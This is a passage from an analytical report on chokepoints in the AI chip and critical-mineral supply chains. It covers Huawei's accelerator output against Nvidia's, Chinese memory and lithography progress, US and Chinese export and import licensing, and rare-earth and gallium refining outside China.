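A buyer who needs N systems has distributed dependence only if this number is at least N for every bloc. The chain is only as distributed as its least distributed layer, so if one bloc controls a layer, diversity in the others cannot make up for it. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining suppliers' products work together.

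If two firms sell 60 and 40 per cent of the world's accelerators, the concentration index for that layer is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. If both make their chips with machines from a single company, the machine layer scores 10,000. A buyer refused by one accelerator firm can turn to the other if it has spare capacity, but both firms eventually stop production if the machine maker refuses to supply them, so the buyer has only one independent source. The average of the two scores, 7,600, hides this dependence. An even split between the accelerator firms would lower their index to 5,000 but wouldn't protect the buyer from a refusal by the machine maker.

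The buyer would have some warning, because installed machines keep running for a while. DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML's own staff often provide it.

The rule applies only to essential layers, so a good substitute can exempt a layer from it. In lithography, chipmakers can use DUV instead of EUV if they accept higher costs and more defects. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. But ASML, which supplies the EUV machines, also ships about 90 per cent of the immersion DUV machines that this substitute requires.

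### When control passes to another bloc

A new bottleneck tends to stay in the same bloc when it draws on similar skills. Lithography passed to countries that were already strong in optics and precision engineering. Washington helped choose among them by admitting a European company to its EUV research and keeping Japanese ones out. America's partners in East Asia specialise in both packaging and high-bandwidth memory. China's refineries have equipment makers nearby. Chip performance may soon limit Huawei more than memory does, but the company would still face the same bloc's restrictions.

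Control is more likely to move to another bloc when buyers replace one input with a very different one, as power companies do when they switch from fuel to minerals. Subsidies for chip factories can have a similar effect, because a country that builds more of them needs more gallium and other refined materials. The United States and its partners have advanced chipmaking technology, and China has refined minerals. If neither bloc can cheaply copy the other's speciality, each holds something the other needs.

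### Mutual dependence

Mutual dependence could be a lasting outcome. A government that can cut off a rival will hold back as long as it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh the gain. The one-year pause that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2025 fits this logic. The International Energy Agency estimated that the rare-earth controls China suspended until November 2026 could put $6.5 trillion a year of production in other countries at risk, according to SCI. But a one-year suspension is weak evidence of a stable balance, since both sides could use the time to find other suppliers.

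Pham and Scholten extend the argument to war over Taiwan. They compare the chip supply chain to the testudo, a Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. An invader can pump oil from a captured field, but one who captured TSMC's factories would still need Dutch machines, American design software and Japanese chemicals, so conquest would bring little benefit. This restrains mainly China, because most of those layers belong to the United States and its partners. The restraint is mutual only if Chinese minerals are counted as part of the supply chain.

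The same essay explains why the balance may fail. Every export control gives China a reason to become self-sufficient, and every chip factory built in the United States reduces what Americans would lose in a crisis over Taiwan. As one side becomes less exposed, it has less reason for restraint, and its rival may use its own leverage before losing it. The two sides' dependence on each other will probably also end at different times. If other countries can rebuild mineral refining in years while China needs a decade or more to replace EUV, mutual dependence will last only until the refineries are ready.

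Buyers in other countries may gain little from the balance between the two blocs, even while it holds. Suppose each bloc has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to supply an Indian data centre company over the next decade. If either bloc could supply everything the company needs, it would lose all supply only if both refused, a 1 per cent chance. If it needs chips from one bloc and minerals from the other, the chance of losing at least one of them is 19 per cent. If a single bloc controlled the whole chain, the chance of losing supply would be 10 per cent. Mutual dependence therefore makes the company safer than a single controlling bloc would only if deterrence lowers each bloc's chance of refusing to below about 5 per cent.

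### Shifts that did disperse supply

The history of lithography is also a good objection to the relocation view. In the first half of 2002, ASML had 45 per cent of the market, Nikon 31 per cent and Canon 20 per cent. A chipmaker that lost any one of them could have turned to the other two, and by country the market was less concentrated than in 1989. This competition lasted for years until EUV ended it at the leading edge. The relocation view would therefore have seemed wrong in 2002 but right in 2019, when the first products made with EUV went on sale.

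Other shifts, such as South Korea's switch away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride, have so far dispersed supply without such a reversal. BOFIT notes that more rare-earth refining is taking place outside China, though on a small scale. The IEA projects that the top three producers' share of mined lithium will fall from over 75 per cent in 2024 to below 70 per cent by 2035.

Moving a chokepoint can also leave buyers better off. If new refineries outside China use Chinese equipment, Beijing can no longer cut off the material itself overnight. It can still stop further plants from opening and perhaps withhold spare parts, but those measures take longer to hurt buyers.

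The view that concentration moves to another layer is hard to disprove because some layer will always be the most concentrated, and anyone can say afterwards that control moved there. A fair test requires a forecast that names the next layer and who will control it. The forecast fails if concentration by bloc falls in the layer under pressure and no single bloc controls another essential layer. It also fails if control stays where it was. According to the IEA, the average share of the top three refining countries across six minerals rose from around 82 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2024, which is better evidence that concentration lasts than that it moves.

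Analysts can use graphite to test this view over the next decade. The IEA expects a fifth of battery-grade supply to come from outside China in 2035. If the plants producing it use equipment from several countries, supply will have begun to disperse, but if they rely on Chinese machines, control will have moved to equipment. In both cases, buyers cut off from Chinese graphite would have only that fifth to share.

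## How far China has replaced foreign chips and machines

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022. Four years later, Chinese companies make accelerators in large numbers and have started to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they still print their most advanced chips with foreign lithography machines. Their progress is the biggest current test of whether a chokepoint loses its effect over time once a government uses it.

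### Accelerators

Huawei produces about 80 per cent of the AI computing power from Chinese chip designers, according to the share Epoch AI uses in its September 2026 estimate. It made about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and should make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million over the same period, so Huawei's volume grows from 18 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's. In computing power, however, Huawei's 2026 output is 0.88 million H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent, because the average Nvidia chip has six to seven times the computing power of the average Huawei chip.

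Epoch AI bases its Huawei figure on memory supply, because a shortage of memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory is enough for. The last column below is an approximate conversion using Epoch AI's method.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese makers can supply | 380,000 |
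| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

The conversion divides a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The older 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where it counts as about 0.8 of an H100. This overstates the 910C's usefulness to developers who use 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. If the comparison assumed 8-bit work throughout, Huawei's total would be closer to 0.7 million H100 equivalents.

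The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei had already used about 7.6 million to make accelerators, including stacks lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 of the 910C, which takes eight stacks, if 80 per cent of the packages work. HBM smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000.

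Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. Its total for Huawei is more certain than the split between chips, because the total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei reaches only 6 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of Huawei's 2026 units and more than two-fifths of their total computing power. Many of the 910C's logic dies also reportedly came from TSMC. Without any foreign memory, Huawei would make about 0.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and three-quarters of that computing power would come from the 950PR. That chip moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR is suited to processing a user's prompt, which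 takes a lot of calculation, but is worse at generating the answer, which requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 accelerators in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. In Huawei's system, data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. The gap with Nvidia could be smaller than the figures for single chips suggest, but Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well its system works.

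Huawei's software, however, probably widens the gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this weakness could shrink because developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can then fix, which is the process the erosion view predicts. So far, though, Epoch AI reports that developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

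### Memory

CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, only recently began to expand HBM production. At the end of 2025 it was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much.

Little of this expansion will reach customers in 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, and CXMT will reach 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year. Accounting for this timing cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

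To find out what will limit Huawei later, Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM. The table gives Nvidia's advantage as a multiple.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | about 200 | about 100 |
| Memory speed per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory speed | 71 | 32 |

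Total computing power is the product of the first two rows. The gap starts near 200-fold because the comparison leaves out stockpiled and smuggled HBM and all 950PR chips. The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's full output is 26-fold. The amount of usable HBM explains most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 Huawei's weaker processors should matter almost as much. More memory would still raise Huawei's output, but by less than it would raise Nvidia's.

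Huawei's total memory speed rises from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028, while its total computing power stays at around 1 per cent or less. Memory speed matters most when a model is generating answers, so Chinese companies may find it easier to run models for users than to train new ones.

The ninefold advantage in 2028 depends on how much memory Nvidia puts on its next flagship chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reported figures range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If Nvidia used more memory per chip, its share of the world's HBM would go into fewer chips and the gap would be smaller. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Epoch AI puts the gap above 20-fold through 2028.

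Competition inside China could also reduce Huawei's supply of HBM. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are increasing production of their own accelerators, which need the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028. A smaller share would hold back Huawei without reducing China's total output.

### Chip factories and lithography

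Huawei's chips will have little computing power relative to their memory, mainly because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, has no EUV scanners and has to print the finest patterns in several passes with DUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20 per cent.

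Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its accelerators between the 2026 and 2028 models. If higher transistor density provides a 20 per cent gain, the company needs more than a threefold gain from other sources, mainly larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which lower the yield. Even if Huawei succeeds, its late-2028 chip would only come close to one that Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

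Chinese toolmakers have begun to produce immersion DUV scanners, which print finer patterns than ordinary DUV machines because a film of water between the lens and the wafer focuses the light more sharply. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a programme that was moving towards limited commercial use in July. These scanners would not let SMIC make denser chips than it does with ASML's, but they could protect its current output if ASML had to stop selling or servicing immersion machines in China, as the MATCH Act would require.

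A fab cannot rely on a scanner until the machine has printed many wafers quickly and accurately, and earlier Chinese machines did not reach that point. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that a Chinese DUV machine drew attention a few years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Analysts quoted in CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026) thought ASML faced greater threats than China's progress in DUV.

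Chinese companies have shown parts of an EUV machine. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex, which came out of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, presented a prototype light source with more than 15 watts of power. The company says 90 per cent of the components are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a scanner needs more than a light source.

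Fifteen watts is far too little for commercial production. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, a year before chipmakers began selling products made with EUV, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). Photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so with the same optics and photoresist, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose a wafer as a 250-watt one. A chipmaker would need many more scanners to produce the same number of chips.

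Raising the output would also require a much stronger laser. The prototype has a 1,000-watt laser and turns slightly more than 2 per cent of that power into EUV light. At 2 per cent, a 250-watt source would need a laser of at least 12,500 watts, and engineers would have to remove the extra heat without disturbing the optics. The prototype can run for 100 hours, or about four days, whereas a fab needs its scanners to work for months with little interruption. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles to mass production. Langdao Silex is developing a more powerful model.

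The company expects to sell a light source in three to five years, while the Korean experts Jo interviewed doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Both could be right, because the company's date is only for the light source. Ahn compared the company to Esol, a South Korean maker of light sources for inspection equipment. Esol could also say that it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but this would mean little for commercial chip production.

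Researchers can have financial as well as political reasons to publicise such early work. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded researchers have to show results and can use prototypes to attract more money. An announcement is therefore weak evidence of when chipmakers will be able to use the technology, although the reported power and running time are useful for tracking progress.

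### American licences and Chinese import limits

Washington and Beijing both now restrict Nvidia's sales to China. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same computing power as an H100 but more and faster memory. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing export applications case by case. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to China through the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

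In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing began issuing its own import licences in August, also case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

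Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power by restricting imports of H200 chips. If all ten companies had the full allowance, they could have bought a million H200s, more than Huawei's output for 2026. In November Reuters reported that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

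Later that month Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried both reports, notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The sales are hard to reconcile with the count of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because together they imply a price of $4,000 a chip, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of those chips as sales to China, or the count is too high.

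Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were small compared with its total revenue. In August it had forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter without counting on any data-centre chip sales to China. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for all of 2026, an average of $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia's licensed sales equalled about 80 per cent of that quarterly average, even though the US and Chinese governments were both limiting them.

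Beijing is creating much of the demand for Huawei's chips by keeping out Nvidia's. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips again as soon as they could, which qualifies the common claim that Chinese suppliers have captured their home market. James concludes that the H200 came too late because domestic chips had already taken over, and an earlier report put Nvidia's share at zero. Domestic suppliers still gain customers and experience from Beijing's protection, but their sales don't prove that buyers would choose them in an open market.

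Chinese suppliers' share of their home market is also a poor guide to China's share of the world's computing power. Suppose Chinese companies acquire 2 million H100-equivalents in a year, half of them domestic, while the world produces 30 million. The next year Beijing stops all imports, domestic output grows to 1.5 million and world output doubles to 60 million. Chinese suppliers now have 100 per cent of their home market instead of 50, but their share of world output has fallen from 3.3 to 2.5 per cent. Chinese companies also acquire a quarter less computing power than the year before. China's share of world output may fall in a similar way, since McGuire expects Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's to halve in 2027.

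Smuggling adds to Chinese developers' supply of chips. Camba's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If all were comparable to H100s, they would equal about a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei has also obtained foreign chips at an earlier stage of production, acquiring about $500 million of TSMC's wafers in 2024 through another company. American rules now require contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced logic chip is for a data centre, and therefore restricted, unless they can show otherwise or its designer has approval. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule of 19 November 2026 leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption. If the rule works, Huawei will depend even more on SMIC.

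### Models built with less computing power

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. This gap is much smaller than the one in chips. Computing power for leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, so a developer six months behind would be using about half as much as the leader. Huawei's output is one twenty-sixth of Nvidia's, and a developer with that fraction of the leader's computing power would be about 2.3 years behind.

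The small gap between Chinese and American models does not mean that China can match American models with Huawei's chips. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Chinese developers can also concentrate scarce chips on one model, because a single training run needs only part of a country's computing power. DeepSeek's experience with R2 suggests that foreign chips still matter for training.

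A chip shortage may limit how many people can use a model more than it limits how good the model is. A company trains a model once but needs more computing power for every additional user. Many Chinese developers avoid having to supply some of that computing power by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the models on their own hardware. A company in Brazil, for example, can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips. It then depends less on American AI developers but just as much on American chips. Chinese open-weight models could therefore be widely used while chips remain a chokepoint.

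The November rule from BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, will provide some evidence of how much rented chips have helped Chinese developers. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres. It requires a licence starting at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. If enforcement is strict and Chinese models then fall further behind, rented chips were probably an important reason the gap had been small.

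### What would favour each view by 2030

A large rise in Huawei's output from Chinese parts would support the erosion view. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies begin processing 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. The estimate is rough because Huawei has not yet published specifications for the chip involved. The case for erosion would also be stronger if Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance kept buying Ascend chips for training while the US and Chinese governments let them buy Nvidia's, or if SMIC printed advanced chips in volume with Chinese scanners.

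The same output could still fit the durability view, since 12–18 million would be only 12–18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But it is between half and three-quarters of Nvidia's output in 2026. If Chinese companies can do most of what they want with that much computing power, American controls will have delayed them by more than four years without giving the United States lasting control over them. Supporters of the durability view should expect Huawei's best chip to remain at least three years behind Nvidia's and SMIC to have no EUV scanner in commercial production. A Chinese EUV light source that ran at 250 watts for months in a working fab would count against that view, though less than a complete scanner would.

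The relocation view predicts that LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking layers of logic, will shift China's dependence to foreign bonding machines. The technique needs machines that join two pieces of silicon so precisely that their copper contacts fuse. The leading suppliers are Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria, and export controls do not cover their bonding machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter, which may reflect Huawei's plans.

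Huawei is starting with phone chips because one defective die ruins a stack, and small dies are less likely to be defective. If 70 per cent of small phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of dies the size of a large accelerator would work, and about 1 per cent of the stacks. Huawei therefore needs much better yields before its first stacked accelerator, due in 2030. If it succeeds with European bonding machines, it will need EUV less but depend on another machine that the same bloc could withhold. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own bonding machine in March 2026. If Huawei can stack accelerators in volume with Chinese machines, the relocation view will have been wrong about this part of the supply chain.

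## Whether mineral refining has spread after export restrictions

China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010 and has restricted a growing list of metals since 2023. Refining is easier to copy than chipmaking, so if using a chokepoint weakens it, the effect should appear in minerals first. Buyers have also had sixteen years to respond to the 2010 restrictions, compared with four years for Chinese companies responding to American chip controls.

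### The rare-earth embargo of 2010

China mined 98 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, citing illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Reports soon followed that China had stopped all rare-earth shipments to Japan. China added export tariffs in January 2011 and more quotas that May. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, report that prices rose between tenfold and 45-fold, depending on the element, before peaking in mid to late 2011.

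China denied ordering an embargo, and Japanese customs records show no obvious pattern of missing cargoes. *Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) nevertheless treats the episode as a real embargo. The trade is normally so small that one ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could have met a substantial part of Japan's demand, which would explain the unclear records. Japan gave way in the immediate dispute by returning the captain, and China then resumed shipments. However, China did not achieve its larger aim of changing the islands' status.

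Japan suffered less economic damage than it had feared. Gholz and Hughes chose the case because it should have favoured China, which had almost all the supply and a customer that seemed unable to do without it. They find that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm. Besides buying smuggled material, Japanese companies and their foreign competitors found ways to use less. In January 2011 General Motors filed a patent for a coating process that cut the dysprosium and terbium in magnets by at least 20 per cent. Toyota later reduced the dysprosium in its Prius cars.

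Stockpiles helped less than one might expect because many Japanese companies added to them during the crisis, fearing that they could not replace what they used. Santoku, a rare-earth company, kept a year's supply of magnet waste for recycling, but its customers asked it to hold two years' supply instead of using what it had.

### What the shock did to innovation abroad

Alfaro and colleagues studied how the restrictions affected manufacturers that use rare earths. They first estimated how much of each element an industry needs, directly and through its suppliers. To do this, they added data on the rare earths in American products to a government table of what 405 industry groups buy from one another. They then combined the elements into one score:

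exposure of an industry = Σ (its requirement for element e × how hard e is to replace)

The second factor runs from 0 for an element with perfect substitutes to 100 for one with none. Dysprosium is the hardest to replace, so makers of motors with dysprosium magnets are highly exposed. Makers of nickel-metal hydride batteries also use rare earths, but their customers can switch to lithium-ion batteries.

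To measure innovation, the economists collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to assign each patent to an industry and identify the ones that make better use of rare earths or replace them. They then tested whether more exposed industries changed more after 2010 than less exposed ones in the same region, using data from 2002 to 2018. They controlled for each industry's total patenting, its subsidies and the demand for its exports, so a general boom in green technology is unlikely to explain the results.

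Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010 than it otherwise would have had. The published standard error implies a range of about 3 to 12 per cent. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points faster each year, or about 3 per cent over eight years. The export effect was strongest in Europe and Japan, and in the United States it was too small to distinguish from zero. In China, the most exposed industries did not see the same gains, and their productivity growth fell relative to other industries.

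These figures compare industries, so they do not show that the restrictions made any country richer. The economists use a model to estimate the total effect. They find that in most industries the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour (σ) is well below one, so a company cannot avoid a higher price by hiring more workers. Rare earths then take up a larger share of its costs, which makes inventions that save rare earths more profitable. In the model, other countries lose considerably if technology cannot change, but their losses almost disappear if it can. The model assumes that China is the only supplier, so it leaves out any help from new mines.

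### Why the 2010 episode supports both sides

China still does about 90 per cent of rare earth processing, so much of the ore from new mines goes through the same chokepoint as before. Mining is less concentrated. Lynas, an Australian company, began producing light rare earths at a plant in Malaysia in 2013, and China's share of mining has since fallen from 98 per cent to about 60 per cent, on the figures Alfaro and colleagues use. Supporters of the erosion view can cite the new mines, along with lower prices and new designs. Supporters of the durability view can cite China's share of processing and the slow growth of mining. New supply took at least two years to reach the market, and both Lynas and the reopened Mountain Pass mine in California produced less than planned.

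Prices fell partly because China lifted the restrictions. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's quotas in 2014, and China removed them the next year. The surge in patents also faded after 2015. The timing is good evidence that the restrictions caused the surge, but it also suggests that companies lose interest in alternatives once supply seems safe.

Manufacturers protected themselves from another embargo by using less rare-earth material, but this also left new mines with fewer customers and made it harder for the mines to survive. Japan's rare-earth industry reported in 2014 that demand for some elements had not recovered after the crisis. Molycorp, the owner of Mountain Pass, went bankrupt. The mine resumed work in 2018 under a new company, MP Materials, in which a Chinese rare-earth company held a minority stake without voting rights.

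### Chinese controls since 2023

| Start | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium exports need a licence | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but the ban on military users remains |
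| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, need a licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment and some battery materials, and on foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China introduced the April 2025 licences in response to new American tariffs. In October it claimed authority over products made abroad with its rare earths, much as the US foreign direct product rule does for goods made with American technology. China suspended the October rules for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea.

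That suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, the Chinese commerce ministry extended it by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China was still negotiating a lasting trade deal with Washington at the time. On 24 November, China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher told the newspaper that this showed goodwill.

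The truce does not cover the April licences. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that exporters must still get permission for each sale of dysprosium and terbium, which makers of high-performance magnets need. The suspended October rules cover five elements, including erbium, which has no known replacement in the repeaters that strengthen signals in optical fibre.

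Short extensions also make it hard to plan a refinery. An investor who starts building this month will open long after January 2027 and cannot know whether Chinese material will then be scarce or cheap. A permanent ban would guarantee customers for the new plant, but while a ban is only suspended, buyers worry about supply without committing to pay for an alternative.

### New rare-earth output outside China

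New refineries reduce dependence only once they are producing, and their output so far has been modest. Their main product is neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), a mixture of light rare earths used in strong magnets. The table shows how many tonnes of NdPr the two companies produced.

| Producer | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas | 2,003 | 2,082 |
| MP Materials | 721 | 1,018 |
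| Together | 2,724 | 3,100 |

Total output rose by 14 per cent in a year, and MP provided about four-fifths of the increase. Lynas produced barely more than in the spring of 2025, although it had spent A$1.5 billion on new capacity. Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describes problems with a water recycling plant and with impurities in the ore. The company has since solved the ore problem, according to International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026), which also reports that Lynas's average selling price rose by 88 per cent in a year. Revenue rose by 55 per cent even though Lynas sold less material, because scarcity had pushed up prices.

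Production of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium is much smaller. Lynas became the first heavy rare-earth producer outside China when it made its first dysprosium in May 2025, according to Argus Media's *Lynas rare earth output rises in 3Q* (2025). In the year to June 2026, Lynas produced 62 tonnes of the two elements, compared with 7,260 tonnes of NdPr. Quarterly output was still uneven, ranging from 8 to 26 tonnes.

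MP expected to begin commercial production of dysprosium and terbium in the last quarter of 2026, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). Its first separation equipment was already running, but an executive warned that even minor disruptions could cause delays of several weeks. The company is aiming for 200 tonnes a year, more than three times what Lynas produced. Iluka, an Australian company like Lynas, reported its first commercial-scale production of both elements in October. Its refinery at Eneabba in Western Australia was 65 per cent complete, according to *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (International Business Times, 2026).

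Buyers also need someone outside China to turn the refined metals into magnets. In November 2025, MP expected to begin commercial magnet production in Texas by the end of that year, according to Scheyder's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers*. A year later, its magnets had passed General Motors' tests, and the first saleable shipments were due by the end of 2026. MP plans to supply Apple from 2027 and to start up a larger factory in late 2028. It expects sales to remain modest and uneven for several quarters because carmakers use up their existing supplies, then adopt the new magnets one model at a time.

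Some of the new plants still depend on Chinese equipment or cost more because they avoid it. The estimated cost of Lynas Rare Earths' larger heavy rare-earth plant in Malaysia has risen from A$180 million to A$294 million. The company attributes the increase to the higher cost of equipment from outside China, stricter customer requirements and general cost increases. China's suspended October rules cover some processing equipment, so Beijing could delay new refineries if it let the suspension lapse. The relocation view predicts this kind of shift to dependence on equipment, but Lynas's purchases show that companies willing to pay more have at least some alternatives.

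### Gallium plants under construction

Companies have announced new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but these have not produced anything yet. China still made 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, and the other producers included Japan and Russia, according to the US Geological Survey's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026).

Two of the gallium projects have reached construction. The American aluminium company Alcoa and the Japanese trading house Sojitz broke ground at the Wagerup refinery in Western Australia in August 2026. They expect to produce 100 tonnes a year, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*. In Greece, the energy and metals company Metlen plans to start production in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Semiconductor Today's *Greece’s METLEN signs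 second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* reports that deliveries to its Japanese customer should start in the third quarter of 2027.

If both plants reach full output and Chinese production stays the same, China's share of world gallium production will fall only from 99 to about 85 per cent. The plants could help more than this small drop suggests. Metlen says its 50 tonnes would cover all of Europe's current demand. European buyers could then lose all Chinese supply and still have enough, so they would meet the condition for distributed dependence even though China still made most of the world's gallium.

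They would meet it only if the gallium stayed in Europe. Metlen has promised about 25 per cent of its planned output to an American technology company and up to 16 per cent to the Japanese customer. That could leave European buyers with only about 30 tonnes in an emergency, unless other sellers made up the difference.

### Which materials matter for chips and for power equipment

Gallium is the most important of these materials for semiconductors, but AI accelerators do not depend on it as they do on silicon. USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information* reports that about 79 per cent of the gallium used in the United States goes into wafers of gallium arsenide, gallium nitride or gallium phosphide. Manufacturers use gallium arsenide for radio and satellite equipment and gallium nitride for power electronics, as Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) explains.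 A gallium shortage would therefore affect equipment around the accelerator, such as power converters and communications hardware, before it affected the logic chip.

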